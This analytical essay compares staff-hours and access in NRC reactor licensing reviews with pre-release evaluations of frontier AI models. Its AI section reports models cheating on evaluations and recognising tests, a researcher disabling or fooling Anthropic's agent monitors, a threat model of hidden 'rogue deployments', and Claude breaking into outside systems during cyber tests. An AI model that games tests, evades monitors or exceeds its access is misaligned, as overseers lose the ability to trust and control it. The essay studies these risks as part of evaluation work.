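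The correlation with cost rises to 0.7 when months of safety review replace total years. This makes sense, because the total years include some long periods when probably little reviewing took place. For example, General Electric submitted the ABWR application in pieces over 18 months, and the ESBWR's rulemaking took 43 months. But a correlation of 0.7 or more would turn up by chance about 12% of the time even if cost and months of review were unrelated.

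Dividing cost by months of safety review gives a clearer pattern. The three designs the NRC certified in the 1990s cost between $530,000 and $620,000 per month, while the AP1000 cost about $790,000 and the ESBWR $1.24 million. The costs also include work before the application and during rulemaking, so these rates overstate the monthly cost of the safety review alone. Still, months seem to have been a fair guide to effort within the 1990s but a poor one for comparing the 1990s with later decades.

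These calculations exclude the two reviews that had not reached a decision, because nobody knows how long they would have taken. Those two had already used more staff-hours than any of the other five.

### Why months and hours come apart

The NRC warned in its staff report that its review durations "may not reflect the actual staff level of effort". One reason is that its planners assumed a reviewer waiting for an applicant's answer would work on another project, so a delay adds months to a review but few staff-hours.

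The review of Mitsubishi's US-APWR had slow periods of this kind both early and late. The NRC had not budgeted for the project, so the review started without enough technical staff. In late 2013 Mitsubishi told the NRC that it would slow its own work because it needed engineers to help restart Japanese reactors after the Fukushima accident. From then on, NRC staff reviewed only one or two chapters at a time. The ESBWR review was nearly finished in late 2011 when the NRC asked for more information on one component, the steam dryer. The NRC certified the design almost three years later.

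Hours can also grow without making a review any deeper. AREVA, the French company behind the U.S. EPR, kept revising its safety report after NRC staff had finished reviewing chapters, so staff had to go back over those chapters to see whether their findings still held. The NRC also tried asking for preliminary answers before final ones, hoping to need fewer rounds of questions, but this made more work for staff with no apparent gain in resolving the issues. Some of the $90.6 million therefore paid for re-reading chapters. The re-reading was necessary, because a finding about an old version may not hold for the new one, but it didn't extend the review to any new claims.

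Effort was uneven within NuScale's first review. By the end of February 2018, 14 months after it applied, the company had paid more than $28 million in fees. It expected to pay $55 million to $65 million in total, including rulemaking, so it had paid between 43% and 51% of the total in the first third of the 44-month review. The expected total was at least 37% above the NRC's original forecast of $40 million, yet the NRC kept to its 42-month schedule, which began when it accepted the application in March 2017.

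### Staff-hours for certifications and combined licences

Costs are only a substitute for hours, and the NRC has since published the hours themselves. Its *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) lists six design certifications that took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff-hours and averaged 179,395. At 150 hours a month, the average is about 100 years of work for one person. The NRC doesn't name the six designs, so nobody can match these hours with the durations above. Even so, the largest review took 2.4 times as many hours as the smallest, while the longest of the five completed reviews in the earlier table took only 1.3 times as long as the shortest.

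Combined licences, which cover both building and running a plant, vary even more. The NRC reports 44,269 to 178,160 staff-hours for eight sites, with an average of 89,261. Bowen and Ponangi of Columbia University obtained figures for eight projects through a public records request, and these range from 31,000 to 157,000 staff-hours (*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, 2025).

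Differences in what each source counted probably explain the gap. The NRC's table covers project management as well as engineering review. Bowen and Ponangi report hours for the safety and environmental reviews, and note that these hours don't account for all the fees an applicant pays. Their figures are lower at both ends of the range, as they would be if they excluded project managers.

Both sources report contractors' work separately from staff work. Bowen and Ponangi report that contractors worked another 8,000 to 65,000 hours per project, while the NRC gives only the contractors' cost, which averaged about $5 million.

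These totals also include environmental reviews, which have little to do with accidents and cover matters such as traffic, land use and whether the region needs the electricity. For three of the projects, Bowen and Ponangi could separate the environmental review from the safety review, and the environmental review took 16%, 25% and 38% of the staff-hours. A project with a difficult environmental review could therefore appear to have had a deeper safety review than it did.

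### Kemmerer: 27 months planned, 18 used

TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is the best recent case for comparing time with effort, because the NRC published a plan for both and later reported how they turned out. In June 2024 the NRC estimated that the safety and environmental reviews would take about 27,000 staff-hours, plus $4 million for contractors. It expected to issue the final safety evaluation in August 2026, 27 months after accepting the application.

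*Licensing Efficiencies*, an NRC web page about the agency's recent improvements, reports that the staff finished in 18 months and used 11% fewer resources than estimated. If staff-hours fell by the same 11%, the calculation is as follows.

| | Planned | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Months from acceptance to final safety evaluation | 27 | 18 |
| Staff-hours | 27,000 | About 24,000 |
| Staff-hours per month | 1,000 | About 1,335 |
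| Equivalent full-time reviewers, at 150 hours a month | 6.7 | 8.9 |

The review took a third less time, while effort per month rose by about a third. Even at the faster pace, the work was equivalent to only nine full-time reviewers, though far more people probably took part.

The 11% saving may not apply equally to staff and contractors. At the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the planned staff time was worth about $8.6 million, which makes the total estimate about $12.6 million and the saving about $1.4 million. The staff's monthly effort rose by 26% if the entire saving came from staff time, and by 50% if it all came from contractors and the staff worked the full 27,000 hours.

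The nine months came off the schedule in three steps. In February 2025 the NRC moved the planned finish from August 2026 to June 2026. In July it moved the date to the end of December 2025. The NRC attributed this second change primarily to "streamlined reviews by management and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards" in the letter announcing it, *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Status* (2025). The staff then finished a month before the new date, according to the NRC (2025).

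The second step accounts for six of the nine months, all from one stage. The original plan allowed nine months for management, legal and advisory-committee review. The NRC's *Kemmerer by the numbers* gives three months for the streamlined review by managers and the committee.

### Did the NRC remove waiting or scrutiny?

The staff-hours suggest that much of the time cut from the schedule was waiting. If the staff had cut their examination in proportion to the schedule, they would have saved 9,000 hours, but they saved only about 3,000. A draft can spend months waiting for a manager's signature, and shortening that wait doesn't reduce the staff's understanding of the reactor.

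The NRC's own account supports this. In *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, Michael King (2025), the agency's acting executive director for operations, credits a small core team, extensive audits and shorter write-ups of the findings. He also notes that staff kept working on the evaluation during that autumn's six-week government funding lapse, and maintains that the lawyers' more focused role sped up the review "without shortcutting any safety aspects". The independent advisory committee also supported the permit.

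But a critic of the faster schedule could find reasons for concern in the same documents. The agency's lawyers had a smaller role because the staff sent them only the parts it thought posed the greatest risk and designated some chapters as needing no legal review. This reduced scrutiny of legal soundness, not of engineering. The advisory committee also concentrated on what was unique, novel or noteworthy, so it gave everything else less independent scrutiny.

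When the NRC moved the date to December, its staff also still had to resolve technical questions, including some about the qualification of materials, the seismic design and the documents supporting the risk assessment. TerraPower submitted a revised safety report on 3 October 2025, five days before the committee's first meeting on the evaluation. The committee sent its letter on 16 November. Three days later, TerraPower replaced parts of two chapters, and the staff completed the final evaluation that month.

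The late replacement raises the question from the 737 MAX case of whether the independent reviewers saw the final version, though the replacement may have been trivial and the committee may have seen a draft. We can't tell from the total hours, because managers, lawyers and committee members probably account for a small share of the work, and even a large cut in their scrutiny would barely change the total.

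The missing 3,000 hours are also hard to interpret. They equal two engineers working full time for ten months, which is enough to examine a difficult subject closely, but they might just as easily have been meetings and duplicate paperwork. Finding out would require the NRC to publish planned and actual hours for each technical subject, along with the questions that staff had expected to pursue but dropped.

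On this evidence, most of the nine months were probably spent waiting. The NRC says it also removed some legal scrutiny, but it is still unclear whether the agency removed technical scrutiny.

Another defence of the schedule is that the committee will review the reactor again when TerraPower applies for an operating licence. The committee listed subjects that deserve special attention at that stage, including sodium fires, the passive cooling system and the reactor's response to a sudden rise in power. A two-step licence is supposed to work this way, but it means that some of the in-depth work people might expect from a reactor review falls outside the 18 months.

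### Hermes and the reuse of earlier findings

Kemmerer's review became more intense as it became shorter, which isn't typical. The NRC reports planned months, actual months and resource savings for six recent reviews. The last column is calculated from those three figures, assuming that staff effort fell by the same percentage as resources.

| Review | Months planned | Months used | Below resource estimate | Change in effort per month |
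|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 1 test reactor | 21 | 18 | 6% | +10% |
| Hermes 2 test reactors | 14 | 10 | 43% | −20% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 | 21 | 13% | −9% |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 | 10 | 29% | About 0 |
| NuScale US460 | 24 | 22 | 8% | About 0 |
| Kemmerer | 27 | 18 | 11% | +34% |

The time a review saved was only weakly related to the effort it saved, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The NRC presents these cases as successes, so reviews that ran late or over budget may be missing. The NRC also wrote the estimates used to measure the savings, and a generous estimate makes a review look more efficient. The agency now plans to cut its estimates of both time and resources by at least 15%.

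Hermes 2 had the largest saving in resources, and much of that saving came from reusing work from the Hermes 1 review. Kairos Power had already received a construction permit for Hermes 1, a small test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hermes 2 consists of two similar reactors with a shared power system. The staff could draw on their earlier safety work, and the NRC granted exemptions that let them use environmental information from the first review.

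The NRC (2024) first announced a larger saving, of "about 60 percent fewer resources than expected", while the later table gives 43%. Both figures can be right, because the staff had finished only the safety evaluation at the time of the announcement and had yet to complete the environmental assessment.

Suppose the safety review used 40% of its estimate and everything else used all of its estimate. The total would be 43% below the estimate if the safety review had made up s of the planned work, where

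0.6 × s = 0.43

so s is about 72%. In the three combined-licence projects that Bowen and Ponangi could break down, safety took between 62% and 84% of the hours, so 72% is plausible. The NRC hasn't given this explanation itself, and the environmental work probably saved something too, but the two figures don't contradict each other.

Staff-hours can understate the depth of a review that reuses earlier work. A reviewer who accepts a sound calculation from Hermes 1 spends almost no time on it for Hermes 2, even though it has been thoroughly examined. The AP1000 review also benefited from earlier work on the smaller AP600, because the NRC assigned some of the same reviewers and reused applicable conclusions. The original AP1000 certification took 46 months, compared with 90 for the AP600. A fair total of staff-hours would include the relevant hours from the earlier review.

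Reusing earlier conclusions can also carry an old mistake into a new approval. Its reliability depends on the quality of the first review and of the check that the designs are alike. Before the AP1000 application, the staff spent several months deciding which AP600 conclusions still applied and which needed more work. Neither duration includes those months.

### Clinch River and Long Mott

Two more reactor projects received construction permits in the autumn of 2026. The NRC reviewed the small boiling-water reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, wants to build at Clinch River in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The review of Long Mott, a planned plant with four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, took the full 18 months.

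The 18-month limit comes from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued in May 2025. The NRC adopted it for new reactors, along with the order's 12-month limit for licence renewals. King notes that Kemmerer was outside the order's scope, although the agency cited the order when it accelerated that review. On Long Mott, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency had proved that it "can do rigorous safety reviews on predictable timelines", quoted in World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Meeting the deadline proves that the timeline was predictable but not that the review was rigorous. If the NRC consistently takes about 18 months, duration will no longer distinguish its deeper reviews from its shallower ones.

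The three headline durations also have different endpoints. Kemmerer's 18 months end at the safety evaluation, while the durations for Clinch River and Long Mott end at the permit. The NRC held Kemmerer's hearing on 4 March 2026 and made its decision on 9 March, so that review took nearly 22 months when measured the same way as the other two.

The original estimates for the newer projects are in the NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2025) and *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2025).

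| | Kemmerer | Clinch River | Long Mott |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate of staff-hours | 27,000 | 25,000 | 28,500 |
| Latest figure | About 24,000, if hours fell by 11% | 16,500, estimated in June 2026 | No final figure |
| First estimate of contractor cost | $4 million | $1.4 million | $1.3 million |
| Acceptance to final safety evaluation | 18 months | Just under 12 months | Between 17 and 18 months |
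| Acceptance to permit | Nearly 22 months | 14 months | 18 months |

At Clinch River, unlike Kemmerer, staff-hours fell along with the schedule. The original plan implied about 1,500 staff-hours a month up to the final safety evaluation, and the revised plan about 1,400. The NRC therefore finished early by doing about a third less work than planned, not by working more intensively.

In *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status*, the letter announcing the cut, Vivanco (2026) credits streamlined processes and fewer redundant activities and says the staff maintained the review's quality, but doesn't list the work they dropped. The agency was still committed to its original estimate in January 2026, according to Sampson (2026) in *Completion of Review Milestones, Tennessee Valley Authority Construction Permit Application*. An outsider can't tell from the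 letter whether the staff found that much of the planned work was unnecessary or examined less.

Earlier work gives some support to the first possibility. The authority already had an early site permit, which approved the site's safety, environmental impact and emergency planning. The reactor also builds on the design and licensing basis of the ESBWR, whose review had cost $78.4 million. The NRC's six early site permits, including Clinch River's, took between 14,626 and 64,940 staff-hours each. The NRC has therefore spent at least 31,000 hours on the site and construction permits together, almost twice as many as on the recent review alone.

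World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026) dates the Long Mott reactor company's first licensing discussions with the NRC to 2018, about seven years before the application. The 18 months include none of that contact. If the staff used all 28,500 estimated hours, they averaged about 1,600 a month, a faster pace than at Kemmerer. But the NRC does not appear to have published the actual total, and Clinch River is a good reason not to assume the estimate was correct.

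### Comparing permits with certifications

Kemmerer's estimated 24,000 hours are about 13% of the average for a design certification. That percentage does not measure the relative depth of the NRC's review, because certification requires a final conclusion on every safety question about the design, while a construction permit needs only a preliminary design. TerraPower did not ask the NRC to approve the safety of any particular design feature, so the staff made no such findings.

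Even two construction permits are hard to compare, because the published totals leave out different amounts of work. Kemmerer's estimate excludes the hearing and apparently also the NRC's review of 13 supporting technical reports, which the agency listed as separate work that needed the same staff. The NRC's staff-hour totals also leave out discussions held before an application. Before its first application, NuScale paid $12 million for eight years of such discussions, or 16% to 18% of all the fees it expected to pay.

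Counting contractors' work can change which review looks larger. Long Mott's estimate of staff-hours was slightly higher than Kemmerer's. But if contractors charged the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, Kemmerer's $4 million would buy about 12,600 hours and Long Mott's $1.3 million about 4,100. Adding these to the staff-hours gives Kemmerer about 39,600 hours and Long Mott about 32,600. These figures are rough because contractors' actual rates vary.

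A better comparison with a certification would add the hours for a reactor's construction permit to those for its operating licence, including contractors' hours and pre-application work. None of the three projects has reached that point. The NRC still has to review Kemmerer's final design, including the subjects that the advisory committee put off, and those hours will be a better measure of how deeply it examined the reactor than the 18 months are.

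## Frontier AI reviews: weeks of access, staff and computing power

The NRC publishes enough about many reactor reviews for readers to tell whether a faster review also took less work. This information is rarely available for outside reviews of AI models. Developers and evaluators sometimes publish how long the evaluators had a model, but seldom how many people worked on the review or for how many hours. They disclose more about the kind of access the evaluators had, which is often a better guide to the review's depth than its dates.

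### How long evaluators had

Most of the dates below come from miclchen's list of access windows. The details of access come mainly from METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for GPT-5, its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its shorter report (2026) on GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of weekdays follows from the dates. A dash means these sources give no details, although a developer's own documents may.

| Evaluator and model | Access window or period of work | Weekdays | Model access and information |
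|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 (2025) | First access four weeks before release, three weeks of work | 17 | The model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | Two weeks | 9 before the first draft | Two versions, some visible reasoning, and answers to a checklist |
| AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Eight days | 6 | – |
| US government centre, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | One week, with at least two or three days of red-teaming | About 5 | – |
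| AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Three working days | 3 | – |
| US government centre, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | One week | About 5 | – |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Less than the 12 days before launch | 8 at most | Two versions |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Eight days | 6 | Two pre-release versions |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire |

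Some comparisons change when only weekdays are counted. The AI Security Institute had eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. The eight days probably ran from one Thursday to the next, since eight working days would have lasted until the launch. If so, they included six weekdays, and the institute's time was cut by half, which is less than the drop from eight to three suggests.

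METR's review of GPT-5 comes closest to the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. METR got its first version of the model 20 weekdays before release day, but it had preliminary results by the 17th, and it is unclear whether its access continued until the release.

None of these sources gives the number of people on any review in the table. The only headcount in miclchen's list is for Microsoft's red team, which had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks. If 70 people each worked one 40-hour week, that would be 2,800 staff-hours. Those hours add nothing to coverage because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

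### What METR did in two weeks

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is unusual because it includes a dated log. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

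All the published results for the final version come from after the warning. METR therefore had about two days to repeat its main tests before it sent the draft, although the whole review lasted two weeks. NRC staff were in a similar position when they had to review chapters of the U.S. EPR application again after AREVA revised them, but METR could run most of its tests automatically.

Those tests measure a model's time horizon. METR gives the model 170 software tasks and records how long human experts need for each. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded that the model, and likely successors over the next six months, posed a low risk of taking over AI research or of surviving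 on their own outside human control. METR did not assess other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

AI also did much of the reading. METR used GPT-5 to search 385 of the test runs for cheating, such as exploiting a bug in the test instead of solving the task. GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14. The same monitor had caught 95% of the cheating cases METR already knew about. If it did as well here, it missed about one case. Staff-hours don't count this reading, so they understate how much of the evidence the review covered. But GPT-5 is an earlier model from the same company as the model it was checking, and the two may share blind spots.

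Access limited other parts of the review. METR looked at only 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, and it hopes to examine the reasoning in all its main tests in future. METR may have used the connection that revealed the reasoning sparingly because it allowed OpenAI to keep the data, and test questions kept by a developer could end up in the next model's training data.

The conclusion also rested on statements METR could not check. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not trained the model in a way that would push it to hide its reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR said it had assumed these assurances were true without verifying them. In a measure of coverage, they count as unexamined claims, much like Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to MCAS within four seconds. The assurances may all have been accurate,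 but METR could not have found out by spending two more weeks with the same access.

### Computing limits and shared connections

METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, its highest budget so far, or at most about 12.3 billion tokens across 385 runs. The model gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first five million per attempt. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, saw no plateau in its simulated cyberattacks. A computing budget that is generous for one test could therefore be too small for another.

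Evaluators may also be unable to use all the resources they have. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers, with a cap on usage. They hit the cap quickly and can't finish large evaluations before the release. Some testers also said they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get.

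Suppose a connection is capped at two million tokens a minute (an invented figure), or 2.88 billion a day. One evaluator could run METR's 12.3 billion tokens in a little over four days. If four evaluators shared the connection equally and each ran that many tokens, each would need about 17 days. An evaluator with an eight-day window could finish less than half of its tests, and adding staff would not help, because all four share the cap. The developer could remove this bottleneck in an afternoon by raising the cap, if it had the computers to spare.

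Axios relies partly on unnamed testers, who have an interest in better access, and gives no figures for how often this happens. The complaint is still plausible because evaluators depend on the developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side" and that this leads to short windows and limited access. A tester who publicly complains about one company's cap on a model may worry about losing access to the next one.

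Money is another limit. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said the company would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to build the test responsibly.

### When existing tests stop working

An evaluator can do useful work in three days if its test is already finished, but Apollo Research would have needed new experiments to assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments to take a long time to develop.

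A new model may behave in ways that make tests written in advance uninformative. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when someone is testing them. Evaluators then have to observe the model's behaviour before they can design an experiment around it, however large their team is.

The developer released the model without Apollo's verdict. An NRC reviewer who needed another experiment could have withheld a safety finding until the applicant provided it. Readers could see from Apollo's refusal that a question was still open, but Apollo had no power to stop the release.

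METR had a similar problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual set-up. METR reported a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

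Seven months earlier, the same choice had made little difference. Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success raised its estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. The two reviews differed mainly because METR's test suite had become less informative, rather than because of how long METR worked. Running the same tests for another month would mostly have made the estimates more precise without resolving the ambiguity.

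METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is reasonable, but much of the evidence came from the developer or from earlier models. METR added that an outside test before release could never establish whether future models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, because answering that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

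### Reviews from inside the companies

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, assessed four companies rather than a single model awaiting release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how the companies used them. The evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

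METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR said its access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR wrote that account for its donors, and the work still relied in places on what companies said about their training. But unlike a time horizon, this conclusion concerns whether a company would notice a dangerous event, which is closer to what people want to know.

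In one part of the project, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which is only 120 staff-hours at 40 hours a week. Acting as a misbehaving model might, the researcher found several new vulnerabilities and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so current models would probably have found the same attack very hard. An outside team that had access only to the model could have spent ten times as long without learning any of this, because the monitoring software runs inside the company.

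METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have similar titles but vary widely in effort. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, but they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

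The larger effort began on 12 August 2026 and lasted eleven weeks. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

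The range was therefore still wide after eleven weeks inside the company. One reason for caution is that METR could not freely use all of Anthropic's systems and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Readers also have less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the information could help competitors.

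The same access led METR to disagree with Anthropic on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement is better evidence of a deep review than eleven weeks of access, because METR had to understand the company's argument well enough to see where it might fail.

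These inside reviews can also include rounds of review and revision. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, then published an updated review in May that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. The report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which had by then been on sale for three months. Outside criticism at that stage can improve the next safety case, but it comes too late to affect the original release.

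### Estimating the staff-hours

Only two of these reviews have enough published staffing data for a direct estimate, so the others need an assumed team size. For METR's model review, the low assumption is two and a half people, its average at Anthropic. The remaining team sizes are guesses.

| Review | Full-time people | Working time | Staff-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's monitoring systems | 1 | Three weeks | 120 |
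| AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 20 (assumed) | Three days | 120 to 480 |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.5 to 10 (assumed) | Two weeks | 200 to 800 |
| METR, AI research at Anthropic | 2.5 | Eleven weeks | 1,100 |

These totals assume a 40-hour week. At 150 hours a month, the rate used for the nuclear estimates, the eleven-week assessment comes to slightly under 1,000 hours. Either figure is less than a twentieth of the roughly 24,000 hours for Kemmerer's construction permit.

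Headcount could easily be a misleading measure of effort here. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the METR team at six. If all six had worked full time for eleven weeks, they would have put in 2,640 hours, well over twice the estimate. The headcount and the estimate can both be right if most of the six worked part-time, or if some joined under the broader access that Anthropic announced in October.

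The totals leave out work done before each review. METR had paid contractors to attempt most of its software tasks to learn how long people needed, and it reuses those timings for every model. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it drew on a time horizon it had measured for other purposes. As with the second Hermes reactor review, a low total may mean the reviewers had good earlier work to build on.

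Employee-like access will probably make such estimates easier, if evaluators choose to publish them. A team working on site has a start date, a headcount and a list of the systems it could use, and publishing these would not help a competitor much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

### Whether the developer's own testing counts

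Boeing's engineers and pilots put far more hours into the MAX than the FAA did, and AI developers likewise test their models before and during outside reviews. Any total of effort should list the companies' own work separately. It is harder to say whether that work also makes a review deeper, and an episode at Anthropic in 2026 provides evidence for both answers.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. In August, staff assembling material for METR noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

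That incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened before the launch, in the same month that Apollo first received the model, but Anthropic did not identify it until six months after the release. The outside evaluators had little chance of finding it because the evidence was in Anthropic's files. Anthropic didn't look in the right place until it had to prepare those files for someone else.

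The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude read those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, which is more than the FAA spent on the original MAX. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

No outside evaluator could have done this search alone, and it surely made Anthropic more likely to find a serious incident. To that extent it adds to the review's depth, but it doesn't add to coverage, because nobody independent did the searching. Claude was also looking for misbehaviour by other versions of Claude, so it may have shared blind spots with the models it was investigating.

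The depth it adds depends on the search's catch rate. Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence of a high catch rate. If the search catches each incident independently with probability r, it catches all four with probability r⁴. At r = 0.5 that is still 6%, so the result doesn't rule out a search that misses half of all incidents. The evidence is weaker still because Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the search.

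METR or another evaluator could test the search by hiding realistic fake incidents among the transcripts. If the evaluator hid 59 fakes and the search found them all, its catch rate for incidents of that kind would be at least 95%, with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Outsiders would then have a reason to give the developer's millions of machine readings some weight, at least for the kinds of incident the evaluator had imitated. Writing the 59 fakes might take a few hundred staff-hours.

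## Whether more reviewers and computing power could fit a multi-year review into weeks

One person working full time works 160 hours in four weeks. The NRC spent an estimated 24,000 staff-hours on the Kemmerer construction permit, so 150 people could match that total in four weeks. The table repeats the calculation for some larger reviews.

| Review | Staff-hours | People needed for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
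| Kemmerer construction permit | About 24,000 | 150 |
| Boeing 737 MAX return to service (FAA only) | More than 60,000 | More than 375 |
| Smallest NRC design certification | 108,000 | 675 |
| Original 737 MAX certification (FAA only) | 110,000 | About 690 |
| Average NRC design certification | 179,395 | About 1,120 |
| Largest NRC design certification | 257,104 | About 1,610 |

The certification figures are the NRC's and exclude pre-application work.

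Outside evaluators of AI models would struggle to provide even the smallest of these teams. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. If 100 of them worked on nothing else, they would need six weeks to match the hours spent on Kemmerer and about 45 weeks to match those spent on an average certification. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the US government's testing centre as "tiny" and without a permanent leader. METR's team inside Anthropic, which averaged two and a half full-time people, would have needed more than four and a half years to match the hours spent on Kemmerer.

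Money is a smaller obstacle. At the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, Kemmerer's hours cost about $7.6 million and an average certification costs about $57 million. AI specialists may charge more, but a leading developer could afford several times these amounts.

Keeping 150 qualified people available is harder. They could review 13 models a year if they worked on one at a time without a break. But if two developers finished models in the same month, the reviews would need 300 people, or one developer would have to wait.

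### What the same hours would buy

After four weeks, 150 reviewers might still not understand an AI model as well as NRC staff understood the Kemmerer reactor. The Kemmerer review took the equivalent of about nine people working full time for 18 months, or 2,700 hours each, while each of the 150 would have only 160 hours. If everyone needed a week to learn about the model and the test software, the team would have 18,000 hours left for the review. Restoring the original total of 24,000 hours would require 200 people, before any allowance for coordination. Some of the people who reviewed Kemmerer may also have spent only a few weeks on it, which would make the contrast less extreme than these averages suggest.

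An hour of review also achieves different things in different fields. NRC staff can compare an application with detailed rules and guidance, while AI evaluators often have to work out what to test before they can begin. But AI evaluators can run the actual product thousands of times, while the NRC had only a preliminary design for an unbuilt reactor. Kemmerer's total also includes an environmental review, much of which would be irrelevant to an AI model. So 24,000 hours is a useful point of comparison, but it isn't an estimate of how much work an AI model needs.

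The NRC also could not have reviewed Kemmerer in four weeks by assigning 150 people. According to King, the agency issued its draft environmental statement on 18 June 2025 and held a public meeting to gather comments 34 days later, on 22 July. That interval alone is longer than four weeks. TerraPower didn't submit its revised safety report until October.

### Which tasks go faster with more people

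Extra people and computers can speed up some parts of an AI review almost in proportion to their number, but they make little difference to other parts.

| Task | What sets the pace | What more resources can do |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing automated tests | Computers and usage caps | Run more tests at once |
| Reading transcripts of test runs | Human or AI readers | Share out the transcripts |
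| Testing separate areas of risk | The slowest team | Let all the teams work at once |
| Judging whether a dangerous answer would work | A few experts | Very little, unless the new people are also experts |
| Designing a test after a surprise | The surprising result | Nothing until the result arrives |
| Retraining and retesting | The developer's fix | Shorten the retest |

Suppose a review covers biology, hacking, deception and safeguards, and each subject takes one team three weeks. Four teams working at the same time can finish in three weeks, while a single team would need 12. The teams still need to talk to each other. If the deception team learns that the model hides its abilities during tests, the biology team may have to discard some reassuring scores.

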